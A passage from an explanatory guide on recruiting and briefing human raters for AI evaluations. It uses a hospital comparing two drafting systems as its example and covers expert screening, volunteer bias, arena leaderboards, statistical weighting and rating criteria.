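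Screening candidates on five or six hard drafts also saves money, because it shows which ones are worth the expense of a longer test. Russell and colleagues paid $2 per article, so the full set of 60 cost about $120 per candidate. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) cites rates of up to $500 an hour for oncologists. At $500 an hour, a three-hour test for ten candidates would cost $15,000.

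Planted errors only measure whether candidates catch the kinds of mistake that the test's writers thought of. The writers may also have missed real mistakes in the drafts they considered sound. If a candidate finds one, the hospital should correct its key and give the candidate credit. Planted errors can test judgments of relevance only in clear cases, such as a reply that answers another patient's question, and they can't show whether a literary critic has good taste.

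### The pilot

Candidates who pass then rate perhaps 20 ordinary drafts using the instructions for the real evaluation. *Xpertbench* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, similarly gave candidates an examination in the subject and then a trial under the same instructions as the main work.

In the hospital's pilot, candidates submit their ratings before they talk to one another, so that a junior nurse cannot quietly adopt the consultant's opinion. Then they meet and explain their disagreements, which can have quite different causes:

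- A rater missed an error and accepts the point when a colleague shows it. If this happens often, the hospital has a good reason to drop that rater.
- The patient's question lacks a fact that the answer depends on, such as which operation she is having. The hospital should add the fact or remove the question.
- Raters understand a criterion differently. The instructions need rewriting.
- Raters hold different medical opinions, and each can defend theirs. The hospital should keep both raters and both ratings.

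The hospital should record how many candidates left at each stage and why. Otherwise nobody can later tell whether the panel lost people because they missed planted errors or because they disagreed with the chair. The record also shows how unusual the remaining raters are. Russell and colleagues' selection suited their aim of learning how well people can detect AI text at their best, but the results do not describe a typical editor.

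### What HealthBench and GDPval did

OpenAI's HealthBench, from 2025, is one of the largest evaluations with expert raters. It tests how language models handle conversations about health. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. The physicians wrote the criteria for good responses, and 186 of them also judged whether particular responses met a criterion.

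Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed these 60,896 judgements and found that physicians were unanimous in 77.5% of cases. Much of that agreement could arise by chance. Physicians answered "met" 77% of the time, and two people answering at random at that rate would agree in 0.77² + 0.23², or about 65%, of cases. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore only about 0.36. OpenAI's own figures for agreement between physicians ranged from 55% to 75%.

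Patwardhan and colleagues describe the screening for *GDPval*, OpenAI's test on professional work, in more detail. The experts who wrote the tasks needed at least four years in their occupation, and averaged 14, along with a record of promotion, recognition and management. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of applicants, and promoted those whose tasks were consistently good to review other people's tasks. It then brought in additional members of each occupation to grade the finished work, so that grading was not left to the people who had written the tasks.

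These graders reached 71% agreement on a measure where picking winners at random would give about 50%. Corrected for chance, their agreement is (0.71 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.42. Other experts later reviewed work by GPT-5 that had lost to a professional's, and in about 23% of their ratings they judged GPT-5's version better.

Neither evaluation reached high agreement, although both used people with strong credentials. Borgohain and Mariathas's analysis suggests that stricter selection would not have raised agreement much in HealthBench. Differences in how strict individual physicians were accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and removing the votes of seven unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. The material they judged mattered more. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation was ambiguous or left out necessary context,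 compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain and 13.4% where the information was complete but the medicine itself was uncertain.

These results are about strictness, but two equally strict doctors can differ greatly in how many real errors they find. Borgohain and Mariathas also saw no benefit when physicians judged cases in their own specialty, but they had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that physician received. That test is too weak to justify giving the hospital's surgical questions to dermatologists.

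In April 2026, OpenAI followed HealthBench with HealthBench Professional, which covers clinicians' own conversations with a model. It has 525 cases, each with its own scoring criteria written by physicians, according to *InclusionMed* (2026). OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a summary for clinicians, adds that three or more physicians adjudicated every example over three rounds of review. This improves on the original HealthBench, where 94% of the cases that physicians judged had exactly two graders, so a disagreement was a tie. Some newer tests of professional work, such as *DAYJOB* (2026), use a model as the judge instead of recruiting graders, though someone still has to choose the people who check the model's judgments.

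### Biases that come with expertise

Experts may have a stake in the result. In *GDPval*, graders could sometimes guess which unlabelled files came from a machine, because OpenAI's models used many dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. A grader who feared losing his job to AI could have marked those files down, and one who had invested in AI could have marked them up. The hospital should ask candidates about shares, consulting work and any part they played in choosing the systems, and exclude anyone with ties to either vendor. General hostility to AI is harder to exclude, but it may show in the planted-error test as a habit of rejecting sound drafts. It would probably lower the scores of A and B about equally, so it is more likely to distort the judgment of whether either system is good enough than the choice between them.

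Experts who trained or work together can share mistakes. About 61% of *Xpertbench*'s contributors belonged to leading Chinese universities, and the project recruited some experts through peer referrals, which tend to bring in people with the same teachers and habits. For *GDPval*, OpenAI looked for professionals from different places, sub-specialties and sizes of company. The hospital can limit how many raters come from its own staff and compare their verdicts with those of outsiders. If only the outsiders reject a piece of advice, the cause may be a local rule. The rule may be sensible for this hospital's patients, but the hospital should check that before it counts the advice as correct.

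Experts can also miss what a novice would find unclear, which affects their ratings of correctness as well as clarity. A cardiologist who reads "stop your blood thinner before surgery" knows which drugs that means, how many days before, and which patients must not stop without asking. She may supply all of this without noticing that the draft leaves it out. Something similar may explain why HealthBench's physicians disagreed so often when context was missing, since each would have filled the gap differently. As a safeguard, the hospital can list the facts a patient needs for each question, have the rater mark the words in the draft that state each one, and count any fact the rater can't mark as missing.

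Finally, many evaluations use convenient experts, such as colleagues, students or the researchers themselves. They know the subject and cost little, but they often know what result the researchers hope for, and a junior colleague may not want to disappoint the person running the study. Insiders can still help before the ratings begin. When Russell and colleagues wanted to disguise AI articles, the first author tried several methods on herself and chose one that could fool her. The outside experts then judged the results, and four of the five still recognised most of the disguised articles. Similarly, hospital staff who set up the systems may write test questions, but neither they nor anyone who reports to the project's leader should rate the drafts.

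### Why agreement is a poor way to select experts

Dropping experts who disagree with the others, on the assumption that they must be careless, will raise agreement among the remaining raters but may make their ratings less valid.

Suppose nine clinicians judge 100 drafts as correct or incorrect. Six of them trained together and follow an outdated fasting guideline, so they misjudge the same 15 drafts and get the other 85 right. The remaining three know the current guideline, but each misjudges five drafts that no one else misjudges. The six agree with each other on all 100 drafts. Any two of the three agree on 90, and each of the three agrees with any of the six on 80.

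| Panel | Average agreement between two raters | Average share of correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| All nine clinicians | 89% | 88% |
| The six who agree most | 100% | 85% |
| The three who agree least | 90% | 95% |

Selecting raters by agreement keeps the six and removes the three who know the right fasting time. A majority vote of the full panel would also give the wrong fasting time, because the six outvote the three. A planted error based on the current guideline would have exposed the problem before rating began.

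*RAVEL* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how well language models plan, write and revise long texts, used a milder form of selection by agreement. The researchers hired 36 people with a background in writing, 23 of whom were studying for a master's or doctorate. Two raters scored each text, and the researchers averaged their scores. Kappa was 0.71, which is high for judgements of writing. The guidelines for one of the tasks included a model passage worth 4 points out of 5, which would have helped raters agree. Before releasing the data, the researchers asked the five raters who had agreed most with the others to recheck all the annotations.

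High agreement is some evidence of care, because people who rush or misread the instructions rarely agree with anyone. Almost any competent reviewer will also catch slips, and the study's own results used averaged scores, which kept the opinions of all 36 raters. But the five may have agreed with the others because they shared the most common taste. Most of the 36 had studied the humanities or social sciences, and someone from another background with a defensible but unusual view of good writing would have had little chance of being chosen. If the five corrected such views along with the slips, the released data would look more consistent than the raters were.

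Feng and colleagues could have reduced this risk by choosing reviewers who could find planted faults, such as a contradiction between two paragraphs, and by releasing the original scores with the revised ones. The hospital can do the same when it has someone recheck its clinicians' verdicts. A reviewer who changes a verdict should name the error that justifies the change, and the original verdict should stand if the two only differ in opinion.

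## Volunteer raters: who comes forward, how far that shifts the result, and what weighting can repair

The hospital also needs patients to judge whether the drafts are clear and answer the question. It can test whether a clinician spots errors, but it can't test whether one patient is typical, because only a group can resemble the hospital's other patients. The cheapest way to recruit a group is to post a notice on the patient portal and accept everyone who responds. If these volunteers judge drafts differently from patients who didn't respond, the ratings will have volunteer bias.

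Paying raters would change who comes forward but wouldn't remove volunteer bias. *Practical Considerations*, a textbook chapter on running experiments, notes that people who take part for money or course credit are still essentially volunteers.

### Who volunteers

Psychologists have worried about volunteers for decades because most of their experiments depend on them. To compare volunteers with everyone else, a researcher needs information about the people who declined. One way to get it is to ask a college class for volunteers, then use test scores the college already holds to compare those who come forward with those who don't. Rosnow and Rosenthal (1997), in *People studying people*, tallied hundreds of results from such comparisons and found the strongest support for five traits that distinguish volunteers.

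| Volunteers tended to be | Number of studies | Share that found a significant difference in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Better educated | 26 | 92% |
| Of higher social class | 46 | 70% |
| More sociable | 19 | 63% |
| More eager for approval | 19 | 58% |
| More intelligent, by test scores | 37 | 54% |

The evidence on age was much weaker. About 14 of 41 studies found volunteers significantly younger, but about nine found them significantly older. Rosnow and Rosenthal call their method of counting significant results crude, and it shows the direction of a difference but not its size. The studies are also old, and they recruited people for psychology experiments and questionnaires rather than for rating AI text.

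At least one later study fits the general pattern. Jarrett (2008), in *Just how representative are the people who volunteer for psychology experiments?*, reports that Finnish researchers mailed a survey to 158 military officers whose personality scores the army already had. The 61 who replied were less neurotic and more conscientious than those who did not.

Rosnow and Rosenthal were most confident that people volunteer more readily when the topic interests them and when they expect the researcher to think well of them. Each finding rested on at least 20 studies. Money helps too, especially a gift that arrives in advance with no obligation attached. Some people volunteer habitually. Across ten studies, the median correlation between volunteering once and volunteering again was 0.52, and it was 0.80 when the second request was for the same task. A hospital that keeps asking its old volunteers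 will therefore keep hearing from the same sort of people.

For AI text, interest in the topic is probably the most important of these. A notice with the words "help us test our new AI" will appeal to patients who already use chatbots, and they may be comfortable with headings and bullet points that put other patients off. It may also appeal to a few who dislike AI and want to say so. The hospital can't tell from the old studies which group will be larger.

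Volunteers have answered questionnaires more consistently than non-volunteers, which suggests they may make better raters, but they have also yielded more to cues about what the researcher wanted. Rosnow and Rosenthal gave both groups a questionnaire in which some items appeared twice. The median correlation between a person's first and second answers was 0.68 among volunteers and 0.48 among non-volunteers. In an experiment by Rosnow and Jerry Suls, students read a message meant to change their opinions. Some had first filled in an opinion questionnaire, which hinted that the researchers expected a change. The hint made volunteers more responsive to the message and non-volunteers less so.

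A wish to do well could explain both results, since someone who wants approval will try to be both consistent and helpful. If raters of AI text behave similarly, which is plausible but untested here, the hospital should not treat volunteers' consistency as proof that their answers are right. It should also keep its own hopes out of the invitation. Volunteers who read that the hospital is proud of its new software may rate both systems generously, and they may favour A if they can tell that the hospital does.

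### How far the result shifts

Whether any of this matters depends on two quantities. Let P be the share of the population that does not respond, Y1 the average answer of those who do, and Y2 the average answer that the others would have given. The true average is (1 − P) × Y1 + P × Y2. Subtracting it from Y1 gives the volunteer bias:

volunteer bias = P × (Y1 − Y2)

A low response rate therefore does not bias the result by itself. If nonrespondents would have answered like respondents, Y1 − Y2 is zero and so is the bias.

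Rosnow and Rosenthal illustrate the formula with a survey that the statistician William Cochran analysed. The surveyors sent questionnaires to 3,116 fruit growers and wrote twice more to those who hadn't replied. One question asked how many fruit trees the grower owned. Unusually, the true number was on record for every grower, including those who never replied, and the average was 329.

| After mailing | Replies so far | Average trees among repliers (Y1) | Average trees among the rest (Y2) | Share not replying (P) | Bias |
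|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 300 | 456 | 315 | 0.90 | 127 |
| Second | 843 | 408 | 300 | 0.73 | 79 |
| Third | 1,277 | 385 | 290 | 0.59 | 56 |

After one mailing, the survey would have overstated the average by 0.90 × (456 − 315), or 127 trees, an error of 39%. Growers with large orchards presumably had more interest in a survey about fruit. Two reminders cut the error to 56 trees, or 17%, although most growers still hadn't answered.

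A researcher usually knows P and Y1 but not Y2, because Y2 describes the people who didn't answer. Late responders can help estimate it. The growers who answered the first mailing owned 456 trees on average, those who answered the second 382, and those who answered the third 340. Someone without the records could have guessed from this decline that the growers who never answered owned fewer still. Assuming they matched the third group gives an estimated average of 358 trees for the whole population, which removes about half of the remaining bias. They actually averaged 290, so even the last growers to reply were not a close match. The hospital should expect the same difficulty. Patients who respond to a third reminder may just be busy, while those who never respond may not read English well enough to take part.

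Known traits of volunteers can also suggest the direction of the bias. Rosnow and Rosenthal describe how the psychologists Maslow and Sakoda reasoned this way about Alfred Kinsey's interviews on sexual behaviour. Maslow had found that people with high self-esteem reported more unconventional behaviour. He and Sakoda then found that students who volunteered for a Kinsey interview had higher self-esteem than those who didn't, and concluded that Kinsey's figures were too high. The hospital can reason similarly about education. Its volunteers are probably better educated than its other patients, and better-educated people probably find medical text easier to follow, so the volunteers' clarity ratings are probably too high.

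Such a bias may not affect a comparison of two systems. Suppose volunteers give A's drafts 4.4 for clarity and B's 4.2, while the other patients would have given 3.8 and 3.6. The volunteers' scores are too high, but A leads by 0.2 in both groups. Now suppose A writes long sentences, which well-educated readers manage easily. The other patients might then have given A 3.2 and B 3.6, and the volunteers would have chosen the wrong system. Rosnow and Rosenthal note that in experiments, too, volunteers can distort an average without distorting a difference, unless whatever makes them volunteer also changes how they respond to what is being tested. The hospital can't count on the bias cancelling out in pairwise comparison, because each vote already records a difference.

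### Two public arenas

The largest evaluations by volunteers take place on public websites known as arenas. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, opened in 2023 as a project of university researchers. A visitor types a question and reads answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor then votes for one answer, declares a tie or marks both as bad, and only afterwards sees the models' names, according to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of how Arena voters' standards have risen over time.

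Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) reported in *Chatbot Arena* that the site collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people in its first nine months. The total had passed three million by the time of *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), and Arena's *$100M in eight months* puts it at more than 82 million. Visitors vote in return for free use of the latest models, which appeals most to people who already follow AI. Chiang and colleagues expected their users to be mainly hobbyists and researchers and acknowledged that this could bias the results. The site, then called LMArena, said that its anonymous contests and rotating users reduced bias. Hiding the models' names stops people from voting for a favourite brand. Rotating the users helps less, because the new ones are also people who enjoy trying out chatbots.

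Chiang and colleagues checked the quality of the votes. They took 160 contests between GPT-4-Turbo and each of two weaker models, and had graduate students at Berkeley judge the answers again after looking up the facts. Arena users agreed with these experts in 73% to 83% of cases, and the experts agreed with each other in 79% to 90%. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because GPT-4-Turbo won most of the contests with both groups of judges. If ties are left out, people who voted independently at the same win rates would have agreed in 67% to 75% of cases. The check also can't show that voters represent the public, because graduate students at Berkeley and people who test chatbots for fun may well share tastes that most AI users don't.

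The mix of voters can matter a good deal. In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) divided Arena votes into four groups by prompt language. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strongest model in the pooled votes but did significantly worse in some languages. In the early data that Chiang and colleagues describe, 77% of conversations were in English, so a pooled ranking mostly reflected what English-speaking visitors liked.

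The French government runs a similar site, compar:IA, to collect preferences from French speakers. It opened in October 2024. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, who built the site, report in *compar:IA* (2026) that it had collected more than 250,000 votes by February 2026. Visitors receive no payment, badge or ranking. They don't need an account, which makes it easy to take part, and schools and universities use the site widely.

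Termignon and colleagues report that compar:IA's users lean towards people already interested in AI or digital tools, and that the project's outreach through schools and other institutions strengthens this tendency. They do not ask visitors for their age, education or occupation, so they can't measure how unusual the group is or weight the votes to correct for it. They therefore describe the site's leaderboard as indicative. The group is also likely to change, because a national digital-skills platform has added compar:IA to its AI course, which Termignon and colleagues expect to bring more than 1.5 million students in 2026. If a model rises in the ranking that year, students' tastes could be the reason, but researchers couldn't tell from the data.

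On both sites, the volunteers choose the questions as well as the winning answers. Termignon and colleagues suspect that visitors often write short prompts to test the models instead of bringing a real task. Because the project may publish any prompt, people also hold back confidential questions and questions about their work. Health makes up only 3.2% of the topics on compar:IA. An arena ranking thus reflects how enthusiasts judge answers to the questions they like to ask. The hospital can at least avoid the bias in the questions, because it has a file of real patient questions and can decide which ones its raters see.

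### Why more votes do not help

It is tempting to think that millions of votes must outweigh a slight imbalance among the voters. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng worked out how much an imbalance costs. Suppose that R is 1 for each person who votes and 0 for everyone else, and that G is 1 for each person who prefers A and 0 for each who prefers B. The share of votes for A is the average of R × G divided by the average of R. Subtracting the true share, which is the average of G, leaves

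error = covariance of R and G / f

where f is the fraction of the population that votes. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)). The error is therefore

error = correlation × √((1 − f) / f) × standard deviation of G

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, calls the three factors data quality, data quantity and problem difficulty. The correlation measures how closely people's decision to vote is related to their opinions. The formula gives the same error as P × (Y1 − Y2) but shows the role of sample size more clearly.

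Say a chatbot has a million users and ten thousand of them vote, so f is 0.01. Half of all users prefer A, so the standard deviation is 0.5. Suppose the correlation is only 0.02.

error = 0.02 × √(0.99 / 0.01) × 0.5 ≈ 0.10

About 60% of the votes go to A, an error of 10 points. The 10,000 votes are therefore about as accurate as a random sample of 25 users, which would also have a typical error of 10 points (0.5 / √25). A correlation of 0.02 sounds negligible, and the difference in voting rates behind it would be easy to miss, with 1.2% of A's supporters voting compared with 0.8% of B's.

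The usual margin of error does not reflect this bias, and it shrinks as votes accumulate, a problem Meng sums up as "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." For 10,000 votes the margin is about one point either way, so a leaderboard would show 60% ± 1 when the true figure is 50%. If ten times as many people vote and A's supporters remain one and a half times as likely to take part, the leaderboard will show 60% ± 0.3. If the imbalance instead shrank enough to keep the correlation at 0.02, the error would still be 3 points, as large as that of a random sample of fewer than 300.

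Meng's own figures come from the 2016 American presidential election. He compared a large survey with the actual vote and found a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and saying so in the survey. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, would be as accurate as a random sample of about 400. Meng could calculate the correlation only because the election later revealed the true result. The sample alone can't reveal it, because it includes no non-responders for comparison. No such result exists for AI evaluations, so the 0.02 above is an invented figure and nobody knows the real one for Arena. But with 82 million votes, almost all of the uncertainty about what the wider public prefers must come from who votes and what they ask.

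The formula also leaves out some errors. Meng says it applies only if the recorded answers can be trusted. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to researchers who had used his method on COVID-19 vaccination surveys, stresses that surveys have other faults besides biased samples. If a voter prefers an answer because she hasn't noticed that it is false, recruiting a more representative group of voters won't correct her mistake.

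According to *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026), a review of methods for nonrandom samples, data quality is the only one of Meng's three factors that an analyst can control. The hospital can try to improve it by recruiting differently before collecting the ratings or by weighting them afterward.

### Weighting the volunteers to match the patients

Post-stratification divides raters into groups, such as age groups, and gives each group the influence it would have had if the raters had matched the target population. The weight of each rater is

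weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the raters

Suppose 1,000 patients answer the hospital's notice, and each says whether a reply by A or one by B is clearer. The volunteers are much younger than the hospital's patients overall, and younger people are more likely to choose A.

| Age | Share of volunteers | Share of patients | Weight | Prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 60% | 30% | 0.50 | 62% |
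| 35–54 | 25% | 33% | 1.32 | 50% |
| 55 and over | 15% | 37% | 2.47 | 38% |

The raw result uses the volunteers' shares, and the weighted one uses the patients' shares:

- raw: 0.60 × 62 + 0.25 × 50 + 0.15 × 38 = 55.4% for A
- weighted: 0.30 × 62 + 0.33 × 50 + 0.37 × 38 = 49.2% for A

A's lead has disappeared, although no patient has changed their mind. It arose because young people's share of the volunteers was twice their share of the patients.

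Weighting has a cost in precision. Each older volunteer now counts for almost five times as much as each young one, so the result depends heavily on the opinions of 150 people. A standard approximation divides the number of raters by their average squared weight:

1,000 / (0.60 × 0.50² + 0.25 × 1.32² + 0.15 × 2.47²) ≈ 1,000 / 1.50 ≈ 667

The weighted result is about as precise as one from 667 raters who needed no weighting. Its 95% interval runs from roughly 45% to 53%, so the hospital can't tell which system its patients prefer overall. The raw interval, about 52% to 58%, would have led it to buy A. The separate figures for each age group may be more useful than either average, since they suggest that something about A's drafts puts older patients off. The hospital could ask a few older patients what it is.

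Weighting by a trait helps only if the trait is related both to who volunteers and to what they prefer. Weighting by an unrelated trait, such as blood group, would only add noise. The hospital must also know how common the trait is among all its patients. It has records of age, sex and preferred language, but probably none of education or of how often patients use chatbots. It can't simply weight by everything it knows, because three age groups, two sexes and four languages make 24 combinations, and several of them might contain one volunteer or none.

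### HUMAINE: weighting at scale

HUMAINE is the most ambitious attempt to apply these methods to AI models. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow describe it in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026). They built it in response to arenas, which they criticise for relying on self-selected, anonymous users. Through Prolific, they recruited 23,404 people in Britain and the United States, paid £9 an hour, to compare 28 models, most of them from 2025. Each participant chose a topic and sent at least three messages, and the software sent each message to two unnamed models at once. The participant then said which model was better overall and on four narrower criteria, such as communication style.

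Petrova and colleagues filled quotas for 22 groups, or strata, defined by country and by age, ethnicity or political affiliation. Because one person belongs to several of these groups, they used a statistical model rather than weighting each combination separately, as simple post-stratification would. The model estimates a general skill level for each AI model, then adds an adjustment for each age, ethnic and political group. It pulls adjustments that rest on little evidence towards zero, then averages the adjustments according to each group's share in the census. This avoids having to weight combinations that contain almost nobody, but it assumes that the effects add up, so that being old changes a person's preferences by the same amount whatever their politics.

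Age made the most difference. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. Magistral Medium, a model from the French company Mistral, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. Among Britons in the same age groups, it came second and tenth. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the overall winner, did better with older participants. Older people also declared more ties, 12.5% compared with 9.7% among the youngest.

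A tiny difference in votes could produce a shift of 2.8 places among 28 models, because many models in the lower part of the table had almost the same score. Some movement would occur by chance even if every age group had the same tastes. But chance should affect all three figures to a similar degree, because Petrova and colleagues gave their groups similar numbers of comparisons. The contrast between age and the other two traits is therefore more convincing than the size of any one figure. It also suggests that an arena whose visitors are mostly young could rank models very differently from how older users would.

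Petrova and colleagues all work for Prolific, which sells access to participants and so gains if people conclude that free arenas are unreliable and paid, carefully balanced panels are the remedy. Somebody without a stake should repeat the study, though this conflict of interest isn't a reason to dismiss the findings, particularly as the researchers have released their data.

HUMAINE balanced its participants on age, ethnicity and politics, but not on education, the trait that most reliably separates volunteers from other people in Rosnow and Rosenthal's tally. Petrova and colleagues list education and gender among the factors they would like to add. Everyone in the study had also joined a website for paid research, so they were probably more at ease with computers than the average person of their age. HUMAINE gives good evidence that the mix of ages affects a ranking, but it had no random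 sample of the public against which to check its weighted ranking.

### When weighting fails

Weighting by age assumes that within each age group, people who volunteer have the same preferences as people who don't. The hospital's 150 older volunteers therefore represent all its older patients. Suppose 80% of those volunteers use chatbots regularly, compared with 20% of older patients generally. Regular users prefer A 42% of the time, and the others 22%.

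- older volunteers: 0.80 × 42 + 0.20 × 22 = 38%
- all older patients: 0.20 × 42 + 0.80 × 22 = 26%

The 38% figure is accurate for the volunteers but not for the group they represent. Replacing it with 26% lowers support for A among all patients from 49.2% to 44.7%. Weighting corrected the proportion of older people but did not make the older volunteers representative of older patients. The hospital can detect the remaining error only if it asks about chatbot use and knows how common such use is among its patients.

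Weighting can make a result worse. Suppose the older volunteers are unusual in the opposite way, and 60% of all older patients prefer A. The true figure for all patients would be 57.3%. The raw result of 55.4% is 1.9 points too low, while the weighted result of 49.2% is 8.1 points too low, because weighting increased the influence of the older volunteers, the least typical group.

Election polls are a useful test because their predictions can be checked against the actual vote. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) examined a poll for the 2024 American election that had selected its respondents to match the population on known characteristics. The matching did not remove the bias, and when the researchers used the poll to predict Trump's share of the vote, the states with the largest samples had the largest errors. Willingness to answer pollsters evidently depended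 on something the matching characteristics didn't capture. Enthusiasm for AI could easily bias a sample of chatbot raters in the same way.

### Recruiting people who would not have volunteered

The hospital has an advantage over any public arena because it has a list of the people it wants to represent. It can draw 1,000 names at random from everyone who sent a question through the portal in the past year and invite only those people. Some will still refuse, but no one can join just because they saw an advertisement.

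The hospital should then invite everyone in its sample more than once, as the fruit-grower survey did. A portal message might bring in 10% of the sample, and adding a letter and a phone call might raise that to 60%. If the people who respond differ from the rest by 12 points, the bias is 0.90 × 12, or 10.8 points, at a 10% response and 0.40 × 12, or 4.8 points, at 60%. The bias will fall less if the later responders closely resemble those who answered first. The hospital should therefore try methods that reach different patients, such as a paper version, an interpreter, or a phone call for people who rarely use the portal. It should also record which invitation each person answered, to look for a trend from early to late responders.

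Payment attracts people who have no particular interest in AI, but some will hurry and some may let a chatbot do the rating. Rosnow and Rosenthal's findings suggest sending a small gift with the invitation, whether or not the patient agrees to take part. They also advise having someone the patients know make the request. A request to help make the hospital's replies clearer should appeal to a wider range of patients than a request to test AI, although the consent form must still explain what the study involves. Across 20 studies, the median share of people who agreed to take part and then didn't turn up was almost a third, so the hospital would need to book about 60 people to fill 40 places at a group session.

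According to Jarrett, the researchers in the Finnish study recommend comparing participants with the target population on whatever traits matter for the study. The hospital can use its own records to check whether responders and non-responders differ in age, language or number of visits. A close match would be reassuring but would not prove that the two groups like the same replies.

Clinicians can self-select too. If the hospital asks doctors and nurses to volunteer, those who are curious about AI will probably come forward first. The hospital can avoid this by making rating part of the normal paid duties of clinicians with the right expertise, then testing all of them for the panel.

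If the hospital can afford to recruit only a few patients carefully, it can still use their ratings to check those of a larger group of volunteers. Suppose it draws 100 patients at random, persuades nearly all of them to take part, and finds that 35% prefer A. The margin of error is wide, about nine points either way, but the volunteers' weighted figure of 49.2% is still well outside it. The hospital should trust the result from the 100 patients, even though there were 1,000 volunteers.

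## Briefing the raters: criteria, instructions, scales and blinding

Now that the hospital has chosen its panel of clinicians and patients, it has to brief them. The brief is everything the raters read or hear about the task, including the definition of each criterion, the examples, the scale and any information about where the drafts came from. Different briefs can lead equally good raters to different results, so the hospital should write its brief as carefully as it chose its panel.

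### Defining the criteria

Raters may not understand a criterion the way the researchers do. Popp, Keck and colleagues, in *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, asked 20 people to rate short AI-written answers for honesty and comprehensibility. The researchers defined an honest answer as one that was correct, complete, relevant and faithful to a source text. Almost half the participants had trouble judging honesty, partly because they associated it with emotion and with the author's intentions, which they couldn't know.

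Some of the definitions made the problem worse. Popp and colleagues took their definition of relevance from the documentation of an AI evaluation tool, and it described how relevant the source text was to the question. Every answer had the same source text and question, so a rater who followed the definition would have given every answer the same mark.

The definition of correctness in *CQA-Eval* is more useful because it gives raters specific things to check. A correct answer agrees with current medical knowledge, which means it rests on scientific evidence, is as certain as the evidence allows and doesn't contradict itself.

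Even a good definition leaves borderline cases. Elangovan and colleagues cite the seemingly clear question "Is there a dog in this image?", which is hard to answer for a toy dog, a wolf or a tail at the edge of the picture. They recommend that some raters first look for ambiguous cases, and that the researchers decide a few of these and add them to the instructions before the real rating begins. The hospital might find a draft that gives the right fasting time for food but doesn't mention drinks. Nothing in it is false, but a patient could follow it and drink milk, which counts as food. The brief should include this case and the verdict the hospital wants. Examples of perfect and terrible drafts are less useful, because raters would judge those correctly anyway.

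### Whole replies or single sentences

The hospital must also decide how much text a rater judges at a time. *CQA-Eval* tested two options on 100 questions that patients had sent to a health app. Each question had three answers, one by a physician and one each by two older models, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. Six physicians worked in two groups of three, so each of the 300 answers had three raters.

Each physician judged answers in both ways at different times. In one, they rated the whole answer. In the other, they saw the whole answer with one sentence highlighted and rated that sentence, for up to six randomly chosen sentences per answer. They used a five-point scale from "disagree" to "agree", which the researchers later reduced to three points because the difference between "agree" and "partially agree" had added only noise. The researchers also combined the sentence ratings into a verdict on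 each answer. An answer counted as incorrect if any rated sentence was incorrect and as relevant if any was relevant, with a similar rule for risks. The table shows agreement between physicians as kappa.

| Criterion | Whole answer | Single sentences | Sentences combined into one verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Communicating risks | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.27 |

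Correctness suits small units, such as single sentences, because a rater can usually check each one on its own. "Do not eat for two hours before the operation" is wrong regardless of the sentences around it. Relevance depends on how the parts of an answer work together. If a patient asks what causes ringworm, two raters may disagree about whether a sentence on treatment is helpful background or off the point, even though both would agree that the answer as a whole addresses the question.

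Risk communication is even harder to rate because the fault is usually an omission, which raters can't highlight. The definition probably made this worse by requiring an answer to detail "all potential consequences". No short reply can do that, so physicians had to decide for themselves which omissions mattered. It's also unclear which risks an answer about the causes of ringworm should mention.

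The high agreement on correctness also calls for caution. When physicians judged single sentences, all three sources scored between 0.93 and 0.99 out of 1, so there were few errors to disagree about. Two raters who each approved 97% of sentences at random would agree 94% of the time. *CQA-Eval*'s version of kappa assumes that raters using a three-point scale agree by chance only a third of the time, so even these random raters would score 0.91. The physicians surely weren't rating at random, but their agreement doesn't show that they caught the errors. They also repeated their own correctness verdicts less often for sentences (86%) than for whole answers (97%), although they rated only six answers twice.

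The choice of unit also changed the ranking. The physician-written answers scored 0.78 for correctness when raters judged whole answers, well behind GPT-4's 0.92 and Llama's 0.93. They scored 0.99 when raters judged each sentence, ahead of GPT-4's 0.98 and Llama's 0.93. The physician-written answers were the shortest, and the researchers suspect that raters of whole answers mistook length for substance.

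Rating an answer sentence by sentence took an average of 460 seconds, compared with 239 for rating it as a whole. Rating only three sentences would take about as long as rating the whole answer, and the results correlated above 0.8 with those from six. That correlation is partly due to overlap, because the three sentences are half of the six. Even if the ratings of different sentences were unrelated, the expected correlation would be about √(3/6), or 0.71.

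Rating three sentences from each draft may be enough to compare average quality, but not to find rare dangerous errors. If one sentence in a six-sentence draft is dangerous, a random choice of three will miss it half the time. The hospital's clinicians should therefore check every sentence for correctness, then judge the whole draft for relevance, risk warnings and contradictions between sentences. "Take one tablet every four hours" and "take no more than four a day" might each be acceptable alone, but a patient who follows the first around the clock will take six a day.

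### Scores, choices and marked errors

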